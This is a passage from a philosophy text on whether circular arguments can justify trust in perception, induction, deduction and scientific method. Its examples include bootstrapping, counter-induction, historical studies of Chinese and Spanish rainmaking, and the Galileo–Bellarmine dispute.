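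The demand also makes the circularity worse by turning it into premise circularity. In the track-record argument, Ann can believe there was a goldfinch without stating that her senses are reliable. But if a critic requires a further argument for every premise, she will have to defend "there was a goldfinch" by stating that her senses are reliable, which puts the conclusion among her premises. Alston concluded that nobody can justify both a belief that a basic source is reliable and every premise that supports it, because the attempt ends in premise circularity, which he called logical circularity. To avoid the problem, we have to reject one of the two claims. Reliabilists reject the claim that we must know a source is reliable before it can give us knowledge.

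### Sorting the four premises

Whether the argument from usefulness is circular depends on what it is meant to defend and how its defender knows the premises. In the first case, it is meant to defend all of scientific method, including careful observation, controlled comparison and induction.

The *yardstick premise* adds no circularity, since a shipowner can want correct tide forecasts whatever he thinks of science. It would add circularity only if someone's sole reason for judging methods by their predictions was that scientists judge them that way.

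To support the *comparison premise*, we have to count successes. If only scientific observation can confirm them, the count is epistemically circular, because the defender accepts it by relying on the method he is defending. If an untrained fisherman can see that the ship got over the sandbank, the count is not circular as a defence of science, though it would still be circular as a defence of eyesight. Anyone can see that a plane has taken off, but it takes records and statistics to see that a drug prevents one death in every two hundred patients.

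The *attribution premise* is harder to establish by observation. Hume argued that we learn what a thing will cause only from experience, not by examining the thing itself. To show that the methods of science, rather than wealth, produced the good results, we would compare societies or workshops that were equally rich but used different methods. We would then be using controlled comparison to defend controlled comparison. We would also be generalising from the cases we had compared, so a defence of induction would already rely on induction here, before the argument makes any claim about the future. Both circles are epistemic because they concern our grounds for accepting a premise.

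The *projection premise* makes the argument rule-circular if we are defending induction. Our evidence that successful methods keep succeeding consists of past cases, and only induction lets us infer from those that the methods will succeed in the next case.

Which kind of circularity the argument commits depends partly on how we write it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we can always add a rule to an argument as a premise. If our conclusion were that induction deserves trust, and we listed "past success can be expected to continue" as a premise, that premise would come very close to stating the conclusion. If we left the premise out and just drew the inference, the argument would be rule-circular. A sceptic about induction will object to both versions.

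The argument need not be premise-circular, because none of its four premises contains the claim that scientific method deserves trust. Someone could make it premise-circular through careless wording, for example by counting a result as a success only if it came from a trustworthy method and then counting only scientific methods as trustworthy.

How circular Dawkins's answer in Oxford is depends on what it is meant to justify. As a defence of science against its rivals, his list of successes is hardly circular, because anyone can see that planes fly and cars drive. If there is a circle, it is in the step from past to future success, which he left out. But his questioner had asked him to justify the demand for evidence, and Dawkins responded with evidence. Someone who did not already think that evidence matters would have no reason to be persuaded by that answer.

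### Choosing a narrower target

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients get a treatment and which go into a comparison group. Suppose a doctor trusts her own impressions more than these trials, and a colleague argues:

1. So far, treatments that did well in randomised trials have gone on to help patients more often than treatments that doctors recommended from impressions alone.

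*Conclusion.* Treatments that do well in randomised trials will probably go on doing so.

The colleague uses ordinary induction to defend random assignment. He has not assigned anything at random, so his argument is not rule-circular. The doctor also learns from experience, or she would not trust her impressions, so she cannot object to his use of induction.

The argument may still be circular because of its premise. If a disease has killed nearly everyone who caught it, doctors will notice without a trial when their patients start to survive. But if a treatment raises survival from 80 percent to 82 percent, no doctor will notice the difference among her own patients. If the colleague says that only another randomised trial could detect it, he is using trials to confirm the successes of trials, and his argument is epistemically circular. He can avoid this if the doctor will accept another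 kind of evidence, such as hospital records or national death statistics.

Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, use the term "inductive triangulation" for supporting one kind of inductive reasoning with another. They deny that all induction rests on a single principle of uniformity. Scientists sometimes assume that the future will resemble the past, sometimes that distant things resemble near ones, and sometimes that all electrons are alike. Someone who accepts the first assumption can use it to support the second, because distant things, once observed, have regularly turned out to resemble near ones. Evans and Thébault argue that this is a legitimate way to persuade someone who already accepts some form of induction. They concede that it threatens a regress, since the supporting assumption needs support too.

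Narrowing the target can also hide an induction. Papineau points out that chemists need only a few simple observations to establish that copper melts at 1084°C, because the number of possible melting points is limited. But this works only if all pure copper melts at the same temperature, and chemists' reasons for believing that include experience with other substances. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume allowed that one careful experiment can reveal a cause, but he added that the experimenter also relies on the principle that like causes have like effects, which "millions" of experiments support.

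So we can avoid the circle by defending one method at a time, relying on others to do it. The harbour master can defend the tide gauge with a marked pole, and harmonic analysis with the gauge and a log. If the priest keeps asking, the harbour master will eventually rely on eyesight, memory and simple induction. She cannot defend those without using them, but the priest also uses them whenever he steers his boat around the sandbank.

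## Whether a circular argument can still support its conclusion

If every circular argument is worthless, nobody has any argument for trusting eyesight, memory or simple induction. Some philosophers accept this. Others think some circular arguments do support their conclusions, and they need a way to tell which ones. They can ask whether people with a bad method could give an equally good argument for it, whether the argument could have counted against the method, and whether it could persuade somebody who doubts the method.

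### Bad methods that pass their own tests

Counter-induction is the rule of predicting the opposite of what has happened so far. Someone who follows it thinks that the sun, having risen every day, will not rise tomorrow. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used this rule against Max Black's inductive defence of induction. He pointed out that a counter-inductivist could give a defence of the same kind:

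1. In most of the varied cases examined so far, people who applied counter-induction to true premises reached a false conclusion.

*Conclusion.* The next time someone applies counter-induction to a true premise, she will probably reach a true conclusion.

The premise is true, and the step to the conclusion follows the rule. Suppose the tide reaches the mark on 90 days out of 100, and a third forecaster uses counter-induction every morning. He will be right about ten times, and each of his roughly 90 failures will make him more confident that he is about to succeed. The harbour master, judging by induction, thinks his record is a reason to dismiss him, but by his own rule it is a reason to keep him.

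Counter-induction often fails to give a definite prediction, and we can criticise it for this without using induction. If every high tide this month has been 3.1 metres, counter-induction predicts only that the next one will be some other height. But this criticism doesn't apply to yes-or-no predictions, because each answer has only one opposite.

Alston gives the example of a crystal ball gazer. Suppose she sees in the ball that a ship at Lisbon has lost its anchor. She checks by looking into the ball again, and the anchor is still missing. After a hundred such checks she has a perfect record, and she concludes that the ball is reliable. Her argument has the same form as Alston's track-record argument for sense perception, with the ball in place of the eyes.

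Jonathan Vogel's example is more troubling because it involves a good source. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, retells it. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has never checked it and has no evidence about it either way. One day she reasons:

1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.

*Conclusion.* On this occasion the gauge was right.

She does the same on other days, whatever the gauge reads. After fifty days she has fifty successes and no failures, and she concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. But she believed the tank was full only because the gauge read full. If the needle had been swinging at random, she would still have counted fifty successes.

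Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. It is faulty even without the induction at the end. Titelbaum imagines that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so that a single reading would let her deduce that it is always right. Lipton calls the fault self-certification, and compares it to believing a man's testimony because he also says "Trust me!" Roxanne could have avoided it by checking the gauge against a dipstick.

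### Easy knowledge

According to the philosopher Stewart Cohen, many theories of knowledge allow people to reason as Roxanne does. In his example, a father buys a red table, and his son worries that it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. The father answers that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not white under red lights. If he can know just by looking that the table is red, he can apparently also know that the lighting has not fooled him. Cohen objects that this makes knowledge too easy, since the father never looked at the lights.

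In the original story, the son is worried about the lights and so will not grant that the table is red, which means his father's answer cannot persuade him. Cohen later changed the story to rule this out as the answer's only fault. In the new version, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* discusses, the son accepts that his father knows the table is not a white one under red lights, and is just curious how he knows. The same answer still seems wrong, so it must have another fault.

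Cohen blamed the problem on theories that let a source give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. But if we must know that it is reliable first, we are back in Montaigne's circle. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can say that we come to know what the source tells us and that it is reliable at the same time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Van Cleve's objection that this changes very little, because Roxanne could still go through the same steps and would only have to wait until the end to know any of it.

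Melchior also considers the view that the father knows the table is red but does not thereby know that the lights are normal. This view blocks the easy knowledge, but it implies that people sometimes fail to know things they have correctly deduced from what they know.

### The reliabilist reply

Van Cleve, Papineau and Alston all use the reliabilist view of justification to defend some circular arguments. If Ann's eyes are reliable, she is justified in believing there was a goldfinch outside her window. The same goes for the other beliefs in Alston's sample. If induction is reliable too, these beliefs can justify the conclusion that sense perception is reliable, and nobody needs to be justified in believing it beforehand.

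Alston also explains why he does not require Ann to be justified in believing that her eyesight is reliable. If a critic says that seeing the goldfinch is not enough without this further justified belief, we can ask why the two are enough together. Perhaps she should also be justified in believing that this combination is reliable. The critic has to stop somewhere or go on forever, and if he can stop after one step, Alston sees no reason why he could not have stopped before it.

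In *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism*, Papineau bases his version on the claim that people want knowledge because they want to avoid error. They cannot do this by looking through their beliefs for false ones, since each belief already seems true to them, so they have to get their beliefs from processes that generally produce true ones. Such a process has to work in this world, across the circumstances in which people might find themselves, but not in every conceivable world. So if nature is regular enough for induction to work, an inductive argument can give us knowledge that induction is reliable, even though nature might have been different. But Cíntora Gómez, in *¿Es legítima la justificación*, denies that Papineau's rule-circular argument is a genuine justification.

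Reliabilists can explain what is wrong with the crystal-ball gazer's argument. Her beliefs about Lisbon come from an unreliable source, so her record justifies nothing. The counter-inductivist starts from a true premise, but his rule usually leads to false conclusions. However, both explanations depend on facts about the method that we could not learn from the argument itself.

This came to bother Alston. If sense perception is reliable, we can use its track record to show that it is. But he admitted that we can say the same of crystal-ball gazing, and he compared this kind of help to offering "a stone instead of bread". Telling the harbour master that each forecaster could justify his method if it were reliable doesn't help her decide which one to trust.

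Lynch and Silva (2016) develop this worry in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* with a story about two women. Susan believes what she sees, like everybody else. When Sally seems to see something, she believes that it is not there and that she is having an illusion inside a computer simulation. But she always acts as if it were there, so she gets on well. When they look out over a lake one day, Susan remarks that it is beautiful, and Sally replies that there is no lake, though the illusion of one is beautiful. They realise that at least one of them must be forming beliefs unreliably.

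Susan has read Alston, so she defends her eyesight with a track-record argument. Then it occurs to her that Sally could argue the same way, by saying that on Monday she believed she was having an illusion of a goldfinch and that she was indeed having one. Susan becomes less confident in her eyesight.

Lynch and Silva think nobody could blame her for this. But if Alston is right, her argument justified her belief that her eyesight is reliable, and since she has studied his work, she has good grounds for thinking that it did. She would then be refusing to believe something while holding that she is justified in believing it, and Lynch and Silva think she would deserve blame for that. They conclude that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he realised.

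A defender of Alston could reply that Susan is just shaken, and that shaken people may blamelessly fail to believe what they admit they have good reason to believe. This is plausible, but it gives Susan no reply to Sally. She cannot appeal to usefulness either, because Sally finds her way around and catches her trains just as successfully.

### Tests that a method could fail

Roxanne's gauge is reliable, so a simple reliabilist has to say that her procedure justifies her conclusion. Titelbaum disagrees, because he thinks an investigation can support a conclusion only if it could have counted against it. He finds versions of this idea in Karl Popper's work and in Bacon's much earlier *Novum Organum*.

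In his main example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to spend the evening telling the court about his conquests, with true stories if he has made any and convincing inventions if he has not. The jester obeys, and his stories happen to be true. But the king knew in advance that he would hear convincing stories either way, so he has learned nothing about whether the rumour is true.

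We can express this with the usual rule for updating odds. If E is the evidence, then

odds after = odds before × P(E | reliable) / P(E | unreliable)

Roxanne was certain to record fifty successes whether or not the gauge was reliable, so the fraction is 1 and her odds that the gauge is reliable should not change. Suppose instead that she checks the gauge against a dipstick, and that a reliable gauge would agree with it 95 percent of the time and a broken one 20 percent. If the fuel level varies from day to day and the readings are independent, five agreements in a row multiply the odds by about 2,400.

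Vogel doubted that the problem with Roxanne's procedure was that it could never show her conclusion to be false. People know that they are conscious, he argued, even though the process by which they know it could never show that they are not. Titelbaum replies that his own objection applies only to investigations that people begin without justification for the conclusion, and that anyone able to investigate already has justification for thinking she is conscious.

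Douven and Kelp (2013) argue in *Proper bootstrapping* that reliabilists need only restrict bootstrapping modestly, not give it up altogether, to answer the charge that reliabilism makes knowledge too easy.

The possibility of failure also matters for science as a whole. The philosopher Harvey Siegel argued that scientists cannot study how evidence supports theories without begging the question, because they would have to support their answer with evidence in the way the answer itself described. In *Circular Justifications*, Brown (1994) objects to rejecting arguments out of hand because they are circular in this way, since people can test a procedure by its own standards and find that it fails.

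In 2011, for example, physicists working on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled faster than light. The particles had gone about 730 kilometres, from CERN near Geneva to an underground laboratory in Italy, and seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The physicists asked others to look for a mistake. A few months later, using clocks, detectors and statistics, they found two faults in their own timing system: a badly connected optical cable, which had delayed a signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock that ran slightly fast. They also compared their records of cosmic-ray particles with those of a neighbouring detector and found that the timing had been wrong since 2008. After they corrected it, the neutrinos no longer seemed to be faster than light.

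This example supports Brown, but it also shows that whether people find a fault depends a great deal on how hard they look. The physicists searched thoroughly because their result contradicted relativity. The fault had been there for about three years, and it might have stayed much longer if it had produced the answer they expected.

Requiring that an argument could have failed does not rule out every bad method, either. It excludes Roxanne's procedure and the gazer's, but not counter-induction. If the counter-inductivist had been right on most days, he would have had to expect failure from then on under his own rule. His argument could therefore have failed, although it did not.

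### Boats, arches and well-made stories

The OPERA physicists could find the fault because they had other instruments to compare it with. Many philosophers think all our knowledge works like this. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher, compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea because they can never bring it into dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it.

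The philosopher of science John Norton compares inductive support to an arch. No stone in an arch would stay up without the others, yet the arch stands. Builders prop up the stones with a wooden frame until the last one is in place, then take the frame away. Similarly, scientists may adopt a hypothesis provisionally, use it to interpret their evidence, and later find independent evidence for it.

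Where mutually supporting claims come from matters much more than how many there are. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, imagines two friends, Ingrid and Desmond. Ingrid says that all and only Desmond's claims are true, and Desmond says the same about Ingrid's. Either both are right or both are wrong, and a listener cannot tell which. Adding more friends who vouch for each other in a ring would not help the listener.

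Lipton describes a spacecraft with three identical computers that do the same calculations. If one disagrees, the system follows the other two. Suppose each computer is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, two or more will be wrong together only about 0.7 percent of the time. But if all the errors come from a fault in the program they share, the three computers will always agree and still be wrong 5 percent of the time.

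A consistent fantasy is easy to invent. A novelist can describe a harbour where the gauge, the marked pole and the lighthouse keeper's diary all agree on the water level, but they agree because she wrote them that way, so their agreement is no evidence that the harbour exists. In a real harbour, nobody controls all the readings. The water moves the float in the gauge, a clerk reads the pole, and the keeper writes his diary without seeing either. If none of these records tracked the water level, their agreement day after day would be a remarkable coincidence.

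The priest may say that the oracle, his dreams and the flight of birds also agree. The harbour master can ask who interprets them. If the priest interprets all three himself, their agreement is more like that of the details in the novelist's harbour than in the real one. Three priests who wrote their answers without knowing what the others had written would make a better test.

This defence works against invented stories but not against Sally, who has exactly the same experiences as Susan and just as many independent readings. Her account of them all is also consistent, because she adds to each one that it is an illusion. We may reasonably think her account is needlessly complicated, but that appeals to a further standard. Agreement among the readings cannot support this standard, since they agree equally well on her account.

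### Deduction has the same problem

Haack (1976), in *The Justification of Deduction*, argued that deduction faces problems similar to those of induction, although most people think it is better justified. A deductive defence of deduction would be circular, and an inductive one seems too weak, because it would show only that valid arguments usually lead from true premises to true conclusions.

Her main example is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A then B". Logicians can justify it by the truth table for "if":

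1. A is true, and "if A then B" is true.
2. If A is true and "if A then B" is true, then B is true.

*Conclusion.* B is true.

The step to the conclusion is itself a use of modus ponens.

Haack then gave a matching defence of a bad rule, which she called modus morons. It lets us infer A from B and "if A then B". For example, it lets us infer that it rained from "the deck is wet" and "if it rained, the deck is wet". To defend the rule, suppose that B and "if A then B" are both true. Then it is also true that if "if A then B" is true, B is true. Call this statement X. By the truth table for "if", if A is true, X is true. Since X is true, we conclude by modus morons that A is true. Modus morons is the deductive counterpart of Salmon's counter-induction.

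Huber thinks an inductive defence of deduction is stronger than Haack allowed. Whenever we have been able to check an argument that follows the rules of classical logic, it has had either a false premise or a true conclusion. By induction we can infer that all such arguments do, not just most. This defence also lets us distinguish modus ponens from modus morons, because we have seen modus morons fail. If it rains, the deck gets wet, but a wet deck may have been washed on a dry day. The defence does not show that a valid argument *must* preserve truth, which is what logicians usually want.

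Huber also gives a deductive defence of induction, but with a more modest aim. He says the two defences do not form a circle because their aims differ. He compares them to friends who praise each other for different qualities and in different ways. He does not claim to have justified deduction and induction together, so someone who doubted both would have no place to start.

The comparison with deduction helps induction in one way. A sceptic who rejects the inductive defence of induction simply because it is rule-circular would also have to reject the deductive defence of modus ponens. But he relies on rules like modus ponens to get from Hume's premises to Hume's conclusion, so he needs an objection to induction other than rule-circularity.

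If circular support were enough to justify modus ponens, it would also justify modus morons, the fallacy of inferring A from "if A then B" and B. Likewise, if it were enough to justify induction, it would also justify counter-induction. The comparison shows that circular support alone gives us no reason to accept a rule, though it is not a good reason to reject one either.

The philosopher Michael Dummett thought that deduction and induction need different kinds of justification. Since we already accept deduction, he argued, we need only an explanation of why it works, and a circular explanation can still be a good one. For induction, he thought we need an argument that could persuade us. Haack replied that we need persuading about deduction too, because otherwise a circular explanation could justify any belief that everybody happened to hold.

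### Having a reason and being able to give one

Dummett's distinction also applies to sense perception. Alston's track-record argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, but most people have relied on sight all their lives without asking whether their eyes are reliable. Alston thought the argument could give these people a reason to believe what they already take for granted in practice.

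Lynch and Silva explain why this may not be enough. They hold that we give someone a reason only if she would recognise it as one by reasoning consistently from her own principles. If we can defend our most basic principles only with circular arguments, we cannot give a reason for them to anyone who challenges them. They do not think this makes our beliefs unjustified, but people who have to make decisions together should be willing to offer each other reasons. If a port council has to spend public money on a forecaster, the harbour master's private justification will not settle an argument with a member who rejects her whole way of finding things out.

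A circular argument may still be useful to people who already accept the method it defends. Lipton once met a meteorologist who told him, perhaps as a joke, that one of the better ways to forecast the weather was to say that tomorrow would be like today. Someone who already learns from experience could check how well this rule had done before deciding whether to trust it. Lipton thinks evidence of induction's past success can help such people in the same way.

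The priest trusts eyesight and experience, and steers by them like everybody else. He doubts the gauge, the log and the harmonic forecaster's calculations. The harbour master may therefore be able to give him reasons he would recognise, provided he can see that her forecasts succeed, without first accepting the methods she uses to check them.

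## Whether success can be recognised without scientific standards

The harbour master and the priest both want ships to clear the sandbank, and both can see when one has run aground. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend doubted that science and its rivals always agree in this way on what counts as success. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), he asked "What's so great about science?" and what makes it preferable to other ways of living that use different standards and get different results, such as the cosmology of the Hopi, a Native American people. He complained that hardly anyone asks this and that philosophers assume the excellence of science much as the Roman Church's defenders once assumed the truth of its doctrine.

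Feyerabend added the rule that anyone who answers the question may not judge the alternatives to science by scientific standards, because those standards are under examination. If only scientists measure methods by prediction and technology, his rule excludes the premise that this is the right way to measure them.

Kidd (2016) gives a sympathetic reading of the question in his title, *What's So Great about Science?* Feyerabend first asked it in print in 1976, when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing to be the leading scientific culture. Kidd thinks he wanted people to examine every authority they live under, including science. But Feyerabend also made the stronger claim that traditions are neither good nor bad, and seem good or bad only to someone who judges them from within another tradition.

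The rule is reasonable, but it still lets us judge a rival by its own standards, or by standards that both sides share. Feyerabend relied on something like this himself. When a critic assumed that rain dances don't work, Feyerabend asked who had examined the matter. To examine it, someone would need a way to tell whether a dance had brought rain, and the dancers might well agree to one.

### Wanting rain and wanting other things

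Standards can enter at two points. People have to decide which results matter, and they have to find out whether those results occurred.

Xunzi, a Confucian scholar of the third century BCE, thought that sacrifices had no effect on the rain. He still recommended them because they brought people together and showed them their place in society. He could agree that the ceremonies were useless for farming and say that this was the wrong way to judge them. A monk who seeks salvation could say the same about prayer, and so could a family that wants to live in harmony with its ancestors.

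The usual reply is that nearly everyone wants food, health and safe travel, whatever else they want. Some anthropologists and philosophers have doubted that people perform rituals to get these things. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, thought that a rainmaker was releasing his feelings and did not believe he could make rain. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, argue against this view of divination, the use of magical or supernatural means to find out what is hidden. They point out that Greek generals repeated their divinations before important decisions. If the generals had only wanted to raise morale, they would have stopped at the first good omen.

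Hong and Henrich also interviewed 76 villagers from two ethnic groups in southwestern China, the Wa and the Yi. Almost all (96 percent) said that some diviners were better than others. All 16 whom they asked compared consulting several diviners to consulting several doctors. Their later paper, *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, reports that clients among the Nuosu, the largest branch of the Yi, were often sceptical and cared a great deal about accuracy.

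Chinese rainmakers wanted results too. During a drought in 1078, the governor of Fuzhou tried five methods in 20 days. The first Ming emperor told a local god that he would wreck its shrine unless it rained within three days, a threat that makes sense only if he wanted rain.

So the reply is right about a great many people, but it doesn't show how to weigh one aim against another. A village may want rain and still care more about its festival than about a slightly better harvest. People who all want safe travel and clean fish may disagree about whether to dredge the harbour. And a method's record in feeding people is little evidence of how well it would answer unrelated questions, such as how to live. The yardstick premise is therefore fairly secure when both sides promise the same practical result, but much less secure as a claim about the whole worth of a method.

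### A rainmaker who is right 89 percent of the time

Even people who agree that they want rain may find it hard to tell whether a ceremony brings it. Suppose that 80 percent of the dry spells that worry farmers in one valley end within ten days. A rainmaker holds a ceremony in 50 of these dry spells, and rain comes within ten days in 40 of them. The villagers forget half of his ten failures, so they remember 40 successes in 45 ceremonies, or 89 percent, although the ceremony has no effect.

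The villagers were right that it rained. If they had remembered every failure, the rainmaker's success rate would have fallen only to 80 percent, which still sounds impressive. To find out that his ceremony does nothing, they have to look at similar dry spells in which nobody held one. If rain came within ten days in 80 percent of those too, they have no reason to credit him.

Xunzi compared holding a ceremony with not holding one about two thousand years before modern science, so the idea is not unique to scientists. He said that when people sacrifice and it rains, it is "the same as not sacrificing and having it rain". But he gave no figures, and his view remained unusual even among educated people.

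### What Chinese historians wrote down

For *Magic and Empiricism in Early Chinese Rainmaking*, Hong, Slingerland and Henrich searched the official histories of China's dynasties for words meaning "pray" and collected several hundred attempts to start or stop rain or snow. About 89 percent of the outcomes the historians reported were successes, just like in the imaginary rainmaker's record. But the historians gave no outcome for nearly two-thirds of the attempts. The 179 attempts from the Song dynasty, for example, include 37 successes, 2 failures and 140 unknown results.

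A historian might leave out an ordinary success as well as a failure, but Hong and his colleagues have some evidence that failures were more likely to go missing. Rainmakers were proud of their successes and advertised them. In Qing dynasty records, 42 percent of the successes came on the day of the ritual, but others came as much as 30 days later. People who credit a ceremony with rain that falls a month afterwards will seldom have to record a failure. The recorded success rate is therefore probably too high, but we can't tell by how much.

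When a ritual failed, people could say that the rainmaker had been insincere, had made a mistake, or had prayed to the wrong god. Hong and his colleagues think that repeated failures still made people trust a particular method less, though people rarely stopped believing that somebody could make rain. Under official instructions from the Sui dynasty, people were to pray again if no rain had come after seven days, and later to try the local gods. Since most droughts end eventually, people could credit the rain to whichever method they had tried last.

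Chance would also have made some methods look good. Suppose 100 worthless methods each get ten trials, and the chance of rain is 30 percent each time. On average, about ten of the methods will succeed five times, four will succeed six times and one will succeed seven times. People who keep only the methods with the best records will keep these.

The Song government investigated such records with some care before it gave a local god an official title. Officials checked the god's history of answering prayers, and their reports sometimes named the witnesses they had interviewed. The government also promoted a rainmaking method that used lizards, which look a little like dragons, after an administrator said that it had worked for him. The method became so popular that lizards ran short and people used geckos instead. Honest witnesses could confirm that rain had fallen after a prayer, but however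 many there were, they could not show whether it would have fallen anyway.

Hong and Henrich used a computer simulation to study how such beliefs last. In one version, simulated people learned about a technique that worked 10 percent of the time, both from their own experience and from each other. They overrated it even when everyone reported failures honestly, and more so when 30 or 60 percent of failures went unreported. Hong and Henrich assume that people never ask whether a technique does better than chance. They find this reasonable because many problems go away by themselves, and people tend to credit whatever they did just before. When they asked 47 Yi adults how often divination and magic work, the average answer was 64 percent, and only 9 percent of the adults said never.

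The Yi do check their diviners. One diviner drops an egg yolk into water and reads the bubbles to find out which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A client who doubts the answer can ask a second diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the process until they are favourable. Checking is sensible, but this method only compares one divination with another, so it can't show whether either is right.

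Some Chinese writers saw part of the problem. In the twelfth century, Lü Zuqian explained why an ancient chronicle contained so many impressive divinations. People had probably made tens of thousands over 222 years, he wrote, and the chronicler had kept only a few dozen that came true. Four centuries later, the politician Zhang Juzheng imagined three men who each predict something different about the site of a tomb. One is bound to be right, and people will repeat only his prediction. Both lived in a culture that took divination seriously, so Feyerabend could not object that they judged it by the standards of modern science.

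### Prayers that really did predict rain

Remembering the failures and comparing times with and without a ceremony may still not be enough. In *Praying for Rain*, Espín-Sánchez, Gil-Guirado and Ryan (2023) studied the Spanish city of Murcia between 1600 and 1836. They took the dates of the Catholic church's prayers for rain from church records and the dates of notable rainfalls from the town council's separate records. Notable rain was 71 percent more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for rain within the past month.

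Prayers for rain in Murcia predicted rainfall because of their timing. The longer a dry spell has lasted there, the more likely it is to rain the next day. The church tended to pray during droughts, when people most wanted rain and rain was becoming more likely. It then kept praying until rain fell and declared success. The prayers predicted rain even within the same month of the year, so they did not simply follow the calendar.

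A careful citizen who compared days with and without recent prayers would therefore have found what seemed to be good evidence for praying. To see the mistake, suppose that dry spells in the rainmaker's valley end within ten days 50 percent of the time once they have lasted a week, and 80 percent of the time once they have lasted two months. The rainmaker acts only after two months, so if the villagers compare his 80 percent with the 50 percent after a dry week, they will conclude that he helps a great deal. They need to compare dry spells of the same length, with and without his help. If he has acted in every long dry spell, they will have to persuade him not to act during one, or find a similar valley that has no rainmaker.

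Espín-Sánchez and his colleagues also collected evidence on 1,208 ethnic groups worldwide. About 44 percent of groups living where rain becomes more likely as a drought goes on prayed for rain, compared with about 30 percent of groups living where it does not. This evidence is weaker than the daily records from Murcia because they used modern weather data to study old customs. But the difference remained after they accounted for other features of climate and geography. This suggests that people's beliefs about rainmaking respond to experience, even when that experience is misleading.

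The reason for matching dry spells by length can be explained without statistics, so people who aren't scientists can accept it too. If someone prays for babies to be born, but only for women who are nine months pregnant, a birth will soon follow almost every prayer. Nobody would credit the prayers, because the babies were due anyway. A villager who understands this can apply the same reasoning to rain.

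### From lamps to drug trials

When someone flicks a switch and a lamp lights, she already has a comparison, even if she doesn't seem to need one. She knows that lamps stay dark when nobody switches them on, and she can turn this one off and on as often as she likes. Similarly, people can tell that an aeroplane works because everyone knows that heavy metal objects do not usually rise into the air. It is harder to tell whether someone has made it rain, because rain also falls when nobody does anything. Many medicines are also harder to judge, because many patients recover without them.

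Results that anyone can see may give people a reason to trust the methods they need for less obvious results. Suppose the priest distrusts statistics. His assistant takes twenty dice and hides lead in ten of them, so that each of these shows a six one time in three instead of one time in six. A statistician who doesn't know which dice are loaded throws each one 300 times. A fair die will show about 50 sixes and a loaded one about 100, and typical variation is less than ten either way, so she should identify nearly all the dice correctly. The priest can then check her answers by cutting the dice open and looking for the lead, without having to trust her calculations.

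This would be a good reason to trust her with other dice, but a weaker reason to trust her with a drug trial. Patients may drop out, or feel better because they know they have had the treatment. Researchers guard against such problems with further methods, which need their own tests. The priest must also assume that what works for dice works for patients, and he can't open up patients to find out which of them would have recovered anyway.

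The same thing happens with instruments. Anyone can check a telescope's view of a distant ship by waiting for the ship to dock, but she can't check its view of Jupiter that way. If she trusts that view, she is assuming that the telescope works for planets as it does for ships. That is an ordinary inductive step, but she has to take it before she can use the telescope's success with ships as evidence for what it shows of Jupiter.

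People also give science credit in a much looser way. Many of the Yi and Wa villagers preferred hospital treatment because it visibly worked, and because doctors could "see" inside them with CT scans. Hong and his colleagues think traditional rainmaking declined in China as a whole because educated people adopted a new picture of the world, not because anyone had collected better data about rain. Western technology had impressed these educated people, starting with the British navy's ships and cannons in the First Opium War.

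During a severe drought in 1934, a group in Shanghai invited the religious leader Heavenly Master Zhang to perform a rainmaking ritual. Rain followed, but many Western-educated writers still mocked him. Of 66 articles from that year that mentioned praying for rain, 44 percent were clearly hostile, and 90 percent of the hostile ones mentioned no failed ceremony. The writers were right that the ritual did not cause the rain. But good cannons are poor evidence for a theory of the weather, unless the theory was tested with methods like those used to develop the cannons. It would have been fair to ask the writers Feyerabend's question about who had examined the matter.

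### Galileo and Bellarmine

The two sides in the rain example at least agree about when the ground is wet, but in some disputes there is no such result for both sides to accept. In the early seventeenth century, Galileo believed that the Earth moves round the sun, while Cardinal Robert Bellarmine believed that it stands still. As philosophers usually tell the story, Galileo relied on observation, and Bellarmine thought that Scripture outranked observation on questions about the heavens. Each man could defend his method only by relying on it.

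This is the standard example of epistemic relativism, the view that justification holds only within a system of standards and that no neutral ground ranks the systems. Piedrahita, in *Can Hinge Epistemology Close the Door on Epistemic Relativism?*, divides it into four claims:

1. Beliefs are justified only relative to a system of standards.
2. There are radically different systems.
3. No rational method that is independent of these systems can justify one over another.
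4. All the systems are equally valid.

A relativist of this kind need not say that all systems are equally reliable. He can also accept practical reasons for preferring one, such as those Michael Lynch gives for science. *Scepticism, Relativism and a Naturalistic Particularism* describes how a relativist might compare medical researchers with the Azande of central Africa, who consult an oracle by giving poison to chickens. The standards of double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who has had the treatment, justify a researcher's belief about a drug. The relativist says that the standards of the oracle justify an Azande belief about witchcraft in the same way.

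The historical Bellarmine is an awkward example. In 1615 he wrote that if someone demonstrated that the Earth moves, people would have to reinterpret the passages of Scripture that seem to deny it. Nobody had such a demonstration at the time, and the astronomer Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary Earth, fitted the observations as well as Galileo's view did. So Bellarmine was willing to let evidence change his reading of Scripture, but he would have concluded that people had misunderstood it, not that it was false. The rainmakers similarly protected their rituals by blaming a failure on whoever performed them.

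### Whether shared standards can settle the dispute

The philosopher Annalisa Coliva replies that Galileo and Bellarmine did not have radically different systems. Bellarmine had to use his eyes to read Scripture and ordinary inference to interpret it. Coliva thinks everyone relies on observation, induction and simple logic, and that these are "hinges", basic assumptions that nobody can justify because all justification depends on them. People can find out about the planets without Scripture, so trust in Scripture is not a hinge. On her view, Bellarmine used the shared system badly and could in principle have learned to use it better.

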